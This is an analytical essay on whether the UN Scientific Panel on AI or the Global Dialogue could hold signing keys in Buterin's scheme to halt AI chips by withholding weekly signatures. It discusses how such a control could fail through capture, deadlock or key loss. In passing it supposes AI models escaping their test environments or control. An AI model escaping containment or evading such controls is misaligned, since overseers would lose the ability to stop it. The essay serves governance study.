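# The UN Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance as possible holders of AI compute authorization keys

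## The proposal to make AI chips depend on weekly international signatures

Compute authorization is a proposed safeguard for artificial intelligence (AI). The chips in large data centres would run only while they kept receiving a digital signature, a form of electronic approval that outsiders cannot forge. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, proposed a version in which three "major international bodies" sign once a week. He did not say which bodies.

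Later in 2025 the United Nations created two bodies devoted to AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) consists of 40 experts who assess evidence about AI. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) is an annual meeting of governments and other participants. Nobody appears to have proposed that either body hold one of the three keys, but a scheme of this kind needs signers, at least one of them civilian, and few international bodies deal with AI.

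The UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue through Resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. Its resolutions bind the UN itself on matters such as budgets and the bodies the Assembly creates, but for governments they are mostly recommendations. The Security Council has 15 members and can adopt decisions that every member state is legally required to carry out. Its five permanent members, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, can each veto such a decision.

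### How the signatures would work

A digital signature uses two matching keys, which are in effect very large numbers. The signer keeps one key secret and uses it to compute a signature for a particular message. Anyone with the other, public key can check that the signature belongs to that message and that signer, but cannot use the key to produce a new signature. A chip can therefore store the public keys of three organisations and verify their approval without containing anything that would let its owner forge it.

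In Buterin's scheme, manufacturers of industrial-scale AI hardware would build in a trusted chip, a tamper-resistant component that controls whether the rest of the machine can operate. To keep the hardware running, the chip would need valid signatures each week from three international bodies, at least one of which must have no military affiliation. If any signature were missing, the hardware would stop. Laptops and other consumer devices would not have the chip.

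The signatures would also be "device-independent", meaning the bodies would approve all the chips at once rather than issue permits to particular machines or owners. Once the three signatures were public, any data centre could copy them, so the signers would have no practical way to keep one machine running without keeping all of them running. Buterin leaves the content of the signed message open. A date would be enough if the trusted chip had its own clock or counter, so that an owner could not reuse an old approval.

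He adds that the chip could optionally require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. The proof would be "zero-knowledge", meaning that it would establish that the signatures had been published and reveal nothing else. This would prevent three bodies from announcing a pause and then secretly passing the signatures to an army they favoured, because the chips would reject unpublished signatures and publishing them would let everybody's chips restart.

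Earlier proposals for pausing AI, some of which Buterin cites, would have governments register AI hardware and verify its location, which requires a record of who has which chips. The signature scheme needs no such record, although Buterin would still use random inspections to check that the hardware contains the component.

### What the pause is for

Buterin offered the scheme in response to critics in the AI safety community who thought that human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) another three years after that. They argued that, on that timetable, speeding up defensive technology would not be enough, and someone would also have to slow down dangerous technology. Buterin preferred legal liability, first for the users of AI systems, but also for the companies that build and supply them. He would choose the hardware scheme only if he became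 convinced that something more "muscular" was needed.

The proposal aims to let the signers cut the AI compute available worldwide (the processing power that trains and runs AI systems) by about 90 to 99 percent for one to two years in a critical period, for instance after warning signs that a near-superintelligent system was starting to risk catastrophic damage. They might never use this capability. Buterin calls such a cut a soft pause. He thinks the time would be very valuable, because a year in "wartime mode" can achieve as much as a century of complacent work.

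Buterin's case rests largely on the signature being the same for everyone. He considers militaries the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster, and he expects any safety law to exempt the armed forces of the government that passes it. Legislators can add exceptions to a legal shutdown order one at a time, but they cannot exempt anyone from a signature that works on every chip or on none. He makes a similar point about rivalry between states. Export controls on chips are based on the assumption that one side deserves trust and the other does not. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner has gone further, urging the United States to win a decisive lead and then essentially force China to accept limits. Buterin finds that risky and would rather limit everyone equally if the world has to limit anyone.

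Buterin also has a technical reason for acting on hardware. Rules that target other features of AI development go out of date quickly. The California bill SB-1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and the Chinese company DeepSeek then trained a leading model for, by his account, $6 million. Across several generations of AI, however, quality has consistently depended on the amount of processing power available, especially in the early versions of a new approach. Cutting that power by a factor of 10 to 100 could therefore determine whether people can stop a runaway system.

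Buterin expects the ability to pause AI chips to burden developers little until it is used. He thinks the weekly connection would be enough of a nuisance to create strong pressure against extending the scheme to consumer devices. That matters to him because he wants to avoid putting "spy chips or kill switches" in laptops, or forcing harsh measures on small countries.

A refusal to sign would stop only the chips that contain the trusted component, so the 90 to 99 percent reduction depends on how much of the world's compute those chips provide. Buterin speaks of installing the component in hardware as factories produce it, so older chips would keep running, as would consumer devices. To remove 90 percent of the world's compute, the total must be ten times the amount outside the scheme, and to remove 99 percent it must be a hundred times that amount. If, for illustration, every new industrial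 chip carried the component from some date on, compute outside the scheme stayed constant and total compute doubled each year, the world would reach the tenfold ratio after about 3.3 years and the hundredfold ratio after about 6.6. Scrapping old chips would shorten the wait, and new consumer devices, or new industrial chips without the component, would lengthen it. On any plausible version, governments would have to start years before the emergency.

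That is in some tension with Buterin's own caveat. He concedes that both liability and the hardware pause "have holes in them" and calls them temporary stopgaps. He thinks a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today, and the scheme does not cover laptops. He considers a pause useful only if people use the time to harden computer systems, prepare for engineered pandemics, and build better defences against manipulation.

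### Buterin's position in late 2026

Buterin returned to AI safety in November 2026, in a dispute with the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander had attacked "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA), the position that employees who believe their AI company is recklessly building something that could end the world should quit and tell the media and governments why. He wanted to keep room for an alternative, "Plan C". As Buterin (2026) describes it in *Contra Scott on SURA*, companies that take safety seriously race ahead of those that do not. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it at the last moment before the other companies catch up.

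Buterin, who claims only "medium confidence" in his own argument, objects that this amounts in practice to the openly nationalist case for racing, since both start from the belief that we are the good guys and must therefore get there first. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he also argues that if several laboratories adopted Plan C, each could see faster development at the others as a threat, and a small circle of executives, advisers and officials would end up making the decisions about AI.

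Alexander and Buterin are closer on an international pause than this suggests. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes Alexander's reply that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, also counts him as a supporter of a global pause, though he disagrees with most of Alexander's post. Buterin backs slowing the race to build AI data centres, as Francis reported in *Crypto Bubble Check* (2026). The two men differ mainly on what to do if governments never agree.

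It is unclear whether Buterin still favours weekly signatures. EconoTimes reports that he now suggests a "transparent sandbox", which would physically split a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) across several jurisdictions so that no organisation could easily control the full set. A second EconoTimes article, *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), lists public access to models, distributed defences, cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight. The "cryptographic checks" may or may not include signatures on chips. Neither article mentions the 2025 scheme, but both are short news items, so the omission is weak evidence that he has dropped it.

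The sandbox and the signatures both prevent any one party from acting alone. Splitting the weights restrains the organisation that built a particular model, while withholding a signature would stop every equipped chip in the world, whoever owned it and whatever it was running. Buterin still holds the conviction behind the 2025 scheme. He wrote then that safety should not depend on the good guys being in charge, and he objects to Plan C for the same reason.

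### What follows from requiring all three signatures

Buterin could have required only one or two of the three signatures. The number required determines how hard it is to stop the chips or keep them running.

| Signatures required | Refusals that stop the chips | Signers needed to keep them running |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 3 |

Under the three-of-three rule, the world's industrial AI chips keep running only if all three key holders sign each week, so any one of them can halt the chips. This power only partly resembles the Security Council veto. A permanent member's veto blocks a resolution and leaves things as they were, while a key holder's refusal to sign stops the chips within a week.

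The chips would also stop if a key holder did nothing. A body might fail to reach a quorum, argue past the deadline, or lose its network connection, and the effect would be the same as a deliberate refusal, because the trusted component can detect only that a signature is missing. Buterin's claim that the scheme places little burden on developers until a crisis comes therefore holds only if three separate organisations sign on time every week, through years in which little happens.

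Deliberately stopping the chips for one to two years means withholding at least one signature every week for 52 to 104 weeks. If the other two bodies wanted to resume, the third would have to keep refusing under pressure from every government and company with idle data centres. It could also demand concessions unrelated to safety in exchange for its signature, as could any state with enough influence over the body to block its consent.

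The rule favours caution, because a single mistaken body can halt the chips needlessly, while the chips keep running during a real danger only if all three bodies miss or ignore it. If each body independently overlooked a real danger 30 percent of the time, all three would overlook it in about 3 percent of cases (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027). But bodies that read the same reports and consult the same specialists will tend to make the same mistakes, and three keys then protect little better than one. In the same essay, Buterin blames centralised expertise for the years in which the World Health Organization, a UN agency, failed to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. The agency's international standing did not prevent that error, and he does not explain how his signers would avoid a similar one.

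### What a key holder would need

An organisation that can switch off most of the world's AI compute needs the legal authority to do so. A committee needs only a modest mandate to publish a report, because nobody has to act on it. Refusing to sign, however, would immediately cause enormous losses, and any government that objected would have grounds to call the refusal void if the organisation's founding document did not grant that power. The organisation also needs authority to sign, since each signature amounts to a judgement that the chips may safely run for another week.

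The body also needs a rule for deciding whether to sign, and that rule determines what happens when its members deadlock. A deadlock stops the chips if members must approve each signature by vote, but leaves them running if an official has standing instructions to sign every week unless a majority objects. Buterin's scheme allows either arrangement, and a body that chose the second could undo much of the caution in the three-of-three rule.

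Anyone who wants to keep the chips running through a danger has to win over all three bodies, but winning over one is enough to stop them, perhaps to hurt a competitor that depends more heavily on AI. A signing body therefore needs members whom neither governments nor AI companies can instruct, reward or dismiss for their decision. It also needs some distance from the other two signers, so that all three are less likely to make the same mistake.

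The body must also protect its secret key from loss at least as carefully as from theft. A thief who copies one key gains little, because the chips still require the other two signatures. A saboteur who destroys one key can stop the chips, unless the body has a secure backup or the chips have a safe way to accept a replacement. Because the chips would check signatures for years, they also need an algorithm that stays secure for that long. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #197* (2026), the US government and eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, urged a rapid move in early December 2026 to post-quantum cryptography, meaning methods designed to resist quantum computers.

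Few international organisations take any consequential decision 52 times a year, and each week and each of the three signers would add to the risk of a missed signature. A signing body would need staff who could work through holidays, budget crises and cyberattacks, and funding that a displeased government could not cut off.

Finally, states have to accept the arrangement and keep accepting it. No international body makes AI chips, so governments would have to require the manufacturers in their territory to install the trusted component, and would then have to accept the consequences when a signatory declined to sign. A government that changed its mind could tell its manufacturers to leave the component out, and Buterin's proposed random inspections would uncover this only if that government let the inspectors in.

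## The view that both bodies are meant only to advise

Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue could hold a key on the plainest reading of their founding documents, because governments set them up to inform and discuss, without any power to decide. The UN's descriptions of both bodies and the negotiations that produced them support this reading.

### From the Advisory Body to Resolution 79/325

The High-level Advisory Body on AI, which could only make recommendations, proposed both bodies. The UN Secretary-General convened it in October 2023 for twelve months. According to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, its 39 members came from 33 countries, served in a personal capacity, and were chosen from more than 2,000 nominations.

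The committee published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. It made seven recommendations, which the OECD describes as "light institutional mechanisms". The first two were a scientific panel and a policy dialogue, and the others included an exchange for technical standards, a global fund and an AI office in the UN Secretariat. The United Nations said in a press release that the panel would help member states reach a shared understanding of AI and would address the gap between what AI laboratories know and what everyone else knows. The report discussed an international AI agency separately, in its reflections on institutional models, and did not include it among the seven recommendations.

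Governments took up the panel and the dialogue that same month in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, and left the details for later. Digital Watch's *Co-facilitators appointed to lead GDC-related process on defining AI Scientific Panel* reports that the President of the General Assembly asked the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain to lead the talks. The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* lists consultations from January 2025, an outline in February, a "zero draft" in March and four revisions between May and July. The Assembly adopted the result on 26 August without a vote, according to the catalogue entry for its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

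No draft in these records gave either body binding powers. The February outline, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), already limited the Dialogue to "non-binding outputs". It proposed a somewhat more ambitious role for the Panel, which would look out for new developments, give early warnings and initiate some of its own research on gaps in countries' capacity. The final mandate includes none of these three tasks.

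The first revision, in May, came closest to creating a standing political organ. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, published by a civil-society project that followed the talks, describes a "Plenary on AI" under the General Assembly. It would have met twice a year, discussed the Panel's work and elected half of the committee that appointed the Panel's members. The Plenary would have had little to decide beyond those elections and the date and place of the next Dialogue. But it would have given governments a regular forum between Dialogues, and it is easier to add duties to such a body than to an annual conference.

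The proposed Plenary lasted less than three weeks. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* notes that the second revision dropped it and added the word "non-prescriptive" to the description of the Panel's report. In their covering letter, the two ambassadors, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), told delegations that they had worked from member states' edits and compromises between them, but did not name the states that had asked for each change. The political document planned for 2027 was also downgraded from a resolution to a declaration, and then to "common understandings". CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* reports that a resolution had been contentious.

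### What the Panel may do

Under Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Panel's main task is to issue scientific assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The resolution does not entitle it to test models, enter data centres or demand records from companies. If the Panel held a key and suspected a dangerous training run, it would therefore have to rely on whatever the developer or a government chose to disclose.

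The zero draft had also listed AI "capabilities" among the things to assess, but the final text omits the word. This has changed little in practice. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, told the General Assembly in June 2026 that one of the Panel's seven working groups covers advances in AI science and where they may lead. His remarks are in an automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026).

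The Panel presents its assessments in one annual summary report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It may describe a risk, estimate its severity and explain what is known about possible responses, but it may not tell governments which response to choose. It could report, for instance, that several recent models had escaped their test environments, but it could not call for a halt to training.

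This phrase is a bigger obstacle to a signing role than the lack of a signing power. A Panel with a key would be prescribing every week even if it never refused to sign, because each signature would amount to permission to continue and withholding one would amount to an order to stop.

The Panel may issue thematic briefs whenever it thinks them necessary. These are its quickest way to report, because it doesn't need permission or have to wait for the annual report. It can also set up working groups and consult outside experts informally. Its Co-Chairs update the General Assembly up to twice a year "to hear views", which lets governments comment on the work but gives them no right to direct it. The Panel presents its annual report at the Dialogue.

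The United Nations' *FAQ* rules out any regulatory role for the Panel, which "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy". This is the response to a question about whether the Panel's work will lead to binding international regulation, but it doesn't fully settle that question, because governments remain free to regulate based on the Panel's findings.

### What the Dialogue may do

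The resolution makes the Dialogue a "platform" where governments and others discuss international cooperation, share best practices and hold open discussions about AI governance. Two of the seven subjects it lists, the development of safe and trustworthy AI systems and "robust human oversight", are close to the concerns behind Buterin's scheme.

The same list mentions computing power only once, in connection with helping developing countries build capacity in high-performance computing. The only AI compute policy in the Dialogue's mandate is therefore to help more countries get more of it. Many governments care about this. At the June 2026 briefing, Saudi Arabia, speaking for the Arab Group, asked for fair access to computing resources, and Iran warned that countries without them would fall further behind. A forum with that agenda would be an odd choice for switching off 90 percent or more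 of the world's AI compute, though a temporary emergency measure would not strictly contradict that agenda.

The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alongside another UN conference. The President of the General Assembly appoints two Co-Chairs for each meeting, who choose the main topics and draft a summary. The resolution provides for no vote, and the summary is the Co-Chairs' own account, so governments do not agree to its contents by attending. The Dialogue also has no fixed membership. Governments take part together with companies, academics and civil society groups, and no council or executive can act in the Dialogue's name between meetings. The UN's FAQ correctly describes it as "not a regulatory or enforcement body", but holding a key would also require someone to be responsible for it all year.

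### How the non-military limit hardened

The exclusion of military AI was added late and became stricter with each revision. Neither the February outline nor the zero draft contained it. CCIA (2025), a technology trade association, reproduced the zero draft with its own proposed edits. The exclusion first appeared in June, in the second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, as a description of the Global Digital Compact. Three weeks later, the third revision applied it to the resolution itself, and in July the fourth revision extended it to everything the two bodies do.

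| Text (2025) | Wording on military AI | What the limit covers |
|---|---|---|
| Outline and zero draft, February and March | None | Nothing |
| Revision 2, 4 June | The Compact's commitments lie "in the non-military domain" | The Compact |
| Revision 3, 24 June | The resolution "focuses on" non-military AI and "does not touch" military development or use | The resolution |
| Revision 4, 17 July | The resolution and everything the two bodies do are "limited to the non-military domain" | The resolution and both bodies' work |
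| Resolution 79/325, 26 August | As in revision 4 | The resolution and both bodies' work |

The most important change for a key holder is from "focuses on" in the third revision to "limited to" in the fourth. A body whose founding document focused on civilian AI might have argued that it could look at military systems when it had good reason to. "Limited to" leaves far less room for that argument, and the new wording applies to activities, which would include signing.

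Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) put the fourth revision under a silence procedure, meaning it would count as agreed unless a government objected by one o'clock the next afternoon. The Assembly adopted a somewhat different text almost six weeks later, so at least one government presumably objected. Governments reopened the plans for 2027 and the rules for choosing members, but they did not change the military wording.

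The limit to non-military AI appears in the resolution's preamble, which by convention guides how a UN resolution is read, but in none of its twelve numbered paragraphs. A government that wanted the Panel to consider military AI could argue that this weakens the limit, but it would meet resistance. In its FAQ, the UN treats the limit as part of the Panel's scope, and Russia told the Assembly in June 2026 that the Panel's report and work should concern purely non-military uses.

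Buterin's scheme conflicts with this limit because a refusal to sign would stop an army's data centre as well as a film studio's. Even if the Panel judged only civilian risks and the effect on armed forces was a by-product, a military would suddenly lose most of its AI compute. No defence ministry would accept that a body confined to civilian matters had the authority to cause that.

Governments could instead exempt military chips, but the scheme would then lose its appeal, which was that it allowed no exemptions. Buterin expects ordinary safety rules to exempt both the armed forces and companies that work closely with them, and a developer with a defence contract would have a strong reason to claim the same exemption under this scheme.

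The limit would also restrict what the Panel knew, making it least useful in the case that worries Buterin most. If the warning signs came from a military programme, the Panel would have no mandate to examine them. It would have to keep signing in ignorance or refuse on the basis of rumour.

Buterin wants at least one signer without a military affiliation, which the resolution's non-military limit does not guarantee. Affiliation concerns whom a body answers to, while the limit concerns which subjects it may deal with. A civilian court, for example, has no military affiliation but can still rule on what an army does. The Panel probably meets Buterin's condition because its members serve in their personal capacity, although the resolution only requires them to disclose conflicts of interest and does not bar people who work on defence. The Dialogue hardly meets it, because its main participants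 are governments that command armed forces.

### Why power could damage the Panel's findings

The risk that power would compromise the Panel's science is a more durable argument for keeping it advisory than the current wording, which can change. Bengio made a version of this argument in June 2026, after Uruguay, India and the European Union had raised the question of recommendations in various forms. He said the Panel makes no recommendations because doing so would cause it to be "very quickly politicized" and make it hard to stick to the evidence. He said governments should choose among values and preferences at the Dialogue.

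Bengio was talking about recommendations, which governments can ignore. At present, a company or government that dislikes a finding can dispute it or wait for the news to move on. If a key meant that the same finding could idle its data centres within a week, it would have strong reasons to get sympathetic experts appointed, or to court or threaten the existing ones. Ressa told the same meeting that the members had already felt pressure from governments and from a field that depends heavily on industry money, even though the report they were writing binds nobody.

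Holding a key might distort the members' judgement even if nobody pressured them. Suppose a scientist on the Panel puts the chance that a new system will escape control at 5 percent. In a report, she can state that figure and leave readers to decide what to do about it. If she also held a key, she would have to decide whether a 5 percent chance justifies stopping the world's AI chips. She would then have a motive to make her decision look reasonable, by understating the risk if she let the chips run or exaggerating it if she stopped them. Readers could no longer tell which parts of the report were evidence and which were advocacy for a decision she had already made.

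A report can also record disagreement, whereas a dissenting note attached to a signature would not change what the chips do. Bengio described a procedure that allowed any member who objected to the Panel's first report to have the objection stated at the end, but not to block publication. Nobody used it.

Holding keys would also make the Panel less independent of governments. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested that a council of 40 member states approve the Panel's annual report and be able to amend it by a two-thirds majority. They saw a trade-off between scientific independence and political legitimacy, and thought governments would take a report more seriously if they had a hand in it. The UN did not adopt the idea, and according to its FAQ the Panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval. Governments are willing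 to let 40 experts publish what they like partly because they can disregard the result. If the experts could stop AI chips from running, governments would want something like that council, with much more power than Morse and colleagues proposed.

All this is a forecast, because the Panel has never held any power and nobody has observed how holding it would affect the Panel. Bengio also has an obvious interest in reassuring nervous governments. Still, the incentives he points to are ordinary, and it would be surprising if they had no effect.

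### What governments thought they were agreeing to

Supporters of the advisory view can also argue that governments accepted the two bodies because neither had power over governments. The drafts fit that account, although they show only what governments removed, not their reasons. Later government statements also fit it. At a meeting in June 2026, India urged the Panel to "avoid becoming a forum for political negotiation or policy prescription", and Switzerland said the Panel should neither draft political recommendations nor replace talks between governments. Egypt wanted to preserve the central role of member states in decisions on AI governance.

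The United States considered even an advisory role excessive. It let the resolution pass without a vote in August 2025, but in February 2026 it demanded a vote on appointing the Panel's members and voted against them. The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that the US representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and warned the organisation against trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. A government that objects to advisory bodies on these grounds would object far more to giving them authorization keys for AI compute.

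Some want the Panel to be less restrained. Uruguay, on behalf of the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, asked whether the first report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations", and China said it hoped for practical ones. The European Union and the United Kingdom, which both accept that the Panel may not prescribe policy, asked how it would make itself understood when its findings clearly warranted action. Ressa herself told delegates "we recommend" a few minutes after Bengio had explained that the Panel does not make recommendations. But developing countries mostly wanted recommendations on access to technology, finance and training, and none of these speakers asked for authority over anyone's chips.

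### The reply that a mandate is only a starting point

A supporter of giving either body a key could accept this reading of the texts and still argue that it proves little. The mandates reflect what governments were willing to agree to in 2025, and the General Assembly, which wrote them, may revise them, perhaps as early as the 2027 review. No international body currently has the authority to stop the world's AI chips, so requiring a signer to have it already would disqualify every candidate, including whichever bodies Buterin had in mind.

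The reply works well against the argument from wording. It also somewhat weakens the argument from consent, since governments that refuse a power in quiet times may grant it after a serious accident. It is much less effective against the argument about scientific credibility, because a new mandate would create the pressures that Bengio fears.

The advisory view can overstate how much holding power harms scientific judgement. Drug regulators employ scientists who assess evidence and then help decide whether a company may sell a medicine, with billions of dollars at stake, and many people still trust their assessments. Those scientists work under a statute, with permanent posts and procedures for appeal. The Panel's experts serve three-year terms and have other full-time work, as Morse and colleagues noted of the experts in the zero draft. The comparison suggests that scientists can hold power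 and still judge evidence well where institutions protect their judgement, and that the Panel, as governments have built it, lacks most of that protection.

None of this affects the Dialogue much, because it produces no scientific findings that power could distort. But the Dialogue is a meeting, so revising its terms enough to let it hold a key would mean founding a new organisation under the same name.

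### The mandates set against a key holder's needs

| What a key holder needs | The Panel | The Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority to grant or refuse a signature | None, and its reports must be non-prescriptive | None, since it may only discuss and share practices |
| Authority that reaches military chips | None | None |
| A rule for deciding | Its own procedure for approving reports, but none for signatures | None, since the Co-Chairs write the summary |
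| Members whom governments and companies cannot instruct | In principle, since members serve in a personal capacity | No, since governments and companies attend as themselves |
| Capacity to act every week and guard a secret key | No provision | No provision, and at most two days of meetings a year |
| Consent of governments | To scientific advice | To discussion |

The Panel could improve one of these entries on its own, because the resolution leaves it largely free to organise its work. When the Assembly appointed the members, the United Kingdom urged them to agree on how they would use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish the rules. A good procedure for reaching judgements would be useful to a key holder, but only governments could grant the authority to act on those judgements.

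## The view that the bodies could be given the power to sign

The first argument for letting either body become a key holder is that both already exist and have begun work. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, reports that the first Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. The Panel presented a preliminary report there and has since begun to publish thematic briefs. Governments would have to negotiate a founding agreement, a membership rule and a budget for a new organisation before it could make any decisions, and they have already done some of that negotiating for the Panel and the Dialogue.

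Every UN member state can take part in the Dialogue. In its 2024 report, the United Nations Advisory Body counted 118 countries that belonged to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the first Dialogue had never taken part in any discussion on AI. That breadth could help a key holder, because stopping the chips would idle data centres in countries that would have no voice in a scheme designed by a group such as the G7. Their governments would have less reason to object if they had helped choose the signer.

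In the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), Joris de Mooij argues that the UN's advantage is its combination of universal membership and political legitimacy. He concedes that this inclusiveness also makes it harder for governments to agree on more than the minimum they all accept. The argument applies unevenly to the two bodies. The Dialogue has universal membership, but nobody in it could decide to sign. The Panel's 40 members could make that decision, but its universality comes from the General Assembly, which appointed them.

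Governments' interest in AI has grown quickly. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, up from three in 2017. Raising a concern doesn't commit a leader to act, but some governments would at least listen to a proposal to strengthen the bodies.

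### What the 2027 review could change

Resolution 79/325 ends with a review clause, under which the UN General Assembly "may" consider and decide on "the continuation of the terms of reference" of both bodies during the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact. "Continuation" most naturally means a choice between keeping the present terms and ending them, and reading a much larger mandate into the word is a stretch. The Assembly could also decide nothing, in which case both bodies would presumably carry on as they are, since the resolution sets no expiry date for either.

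The Assembly can amend its own resolutions whenever enough members want to, so supporters of expansion don't need the review clause. The review still helps them politically, because it puts the bodies' future on the agenda of a high-level meeting without anyone having to persuade the Assembly to open the subject.

On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue, which will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) dates the review to September 2027, but the resolution specifies only the Assembly's eighty-second session, which runs until September 2028.

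Unlike their predecessors, the new Co-Chairs must hold consultations in which governments try "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance, as an input to the review. Governments would have to agree to the text of these understandings, whereas the Co-Chairs' summary does not need their agreement. If the text listed emergency limits on AI compute as a priority area, a delegation could propose a signing role at the review without surprising the others. If it did not, delegations would have very little time to introduce the idea in the four months between the Dialogue and the review. The first Co-Chairs recorded that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", and a signing role would raise all three issues. De Mooij expects the consultations to set a precedent for what the Dialogue becomes beyond its current mandate.

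Tony Oweke, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, helped secure the creation of both bodies when he was digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission. He told Stokel-Walker that the review, which he expects in 2027 or 2028, could "potentially give it more teeth", by which he meant starting work on "norms and principle-building". Drafting principles would give a body more influence than only hosting discussions, but would not give it the power to stop a data centre. Oweke also said that member states can introduce new resolutions at any time, but he doubted that the recent alarm about AI would change much at the UN in the short run.

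### Guterres's call and the choice of his successor

On 23 November 2026, Guterres spoke at an AI safety summit that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown. According to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), he asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risk within the next year, "backed by independent and credible oversight". That deadline would fall about two months after the September review.

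The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. Independent evaluation matters most for a future key holder, because a body that could examine models against an agreed standard would have grounds to sign or refuse. But as reported, Guterres did not name an overseer or ask for the power to stop anything. He also worded the request more softly at the close of the summit, calling on states to "begin discussions".

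Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, was more willing to talk about stopping AI. When an interviewer asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a frontier laboratory's models in an emergency, she said yes, and that it should be a condition of the sale. Her switch would let Barbados end its own use of a model while the developer went on training and selling it elsewhere. Withholding the signatures in Buterin's proposal would stop everyone's industrial chips, and no country would have a switch of its own. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), Mottley also said that participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. The same participants wanted more compute, and proposed shared regional pools of AI processors.

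Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026. On 4 December, the Security Council still could not agree on which of eight candidates should succeed him (Arab News, *UN still hasn’t agreed on its next secretary-general*, 2026). In leaked results from 30 November, Rebeca Grynspan, a former vice-president of Costa Rica who heads the UN's trade and development body, had 11 of the Council's 15 members in favour and four against, including two permanent members, who have a veto (Xinhua, *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates*, 2026). Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates and Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett of Guyana had eight votes each, one short of the nine a candidate needs. The UN Charter has no rule for what happens if the Council fails to agree (Massoud, *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres’s successor?*, 2026).

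There is no new secretary-general yet whose position on AI could be assessed, and some of the candidates have spoken about it only in general terms. In Xinhua's *UN General Assembly holds dialogues with candidates for next secretary-general* (2026), Olara Otunnu of Uganda promises to harness the opportunities of AI, and the Ecuadoran diplomat Ivonne A-Baki promises to safeguard human dignity in the age of AI. Michelle Bachelet, a former president of Chile, has a more concrete record. As UN human rights chief, she led the work behind a 2021 report that recommended moratoriums on the sale and use of high-risk AI systems, according to *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026). Rafael Grossi runs the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities to check that states are not diverting material to weapons.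 Bachelet and Grossi were both in the race in September, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 3rd straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026), though the field has changed since.

The new Secretary-General will have some influence over the review, because it is based on a progress report that the Secretary-General writes under the United Nations' *Follow-up and review action 13*. A new Secretary-General who wanted stronger bodies could argue for them in that report, but only governments could grant the powers.

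### The agency that the Advisory Body left for later

People who want the UN to have real authority over AI usually propose a new agency. In June 2023 Guterres said he would favour one inspired by the IAEA, and the Advisory Body's terms of reference required it to consider the idea.

In *Governing AI for Humanity*, the United Nations committee decided against proposing an agency with monitoring, verification and enforcement powers for the time being. It wrote that the case for one "has not been made thus far" and that governments had little appetite for an expensive new organisation. It also listed developments that might change its mind: the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain, the deployment of systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, and signs of superintelligence. It warned that if governments waited for a threat to emerge, their response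 might come too late.

At Bridgetown, Guterres described AI systems behaving in ways "even their developers did not always anticipate". That is some evidence of a control problem, but the committee offered no way to measure whether a threshold had been crossed. It left the decision to begin a formal process to member states.

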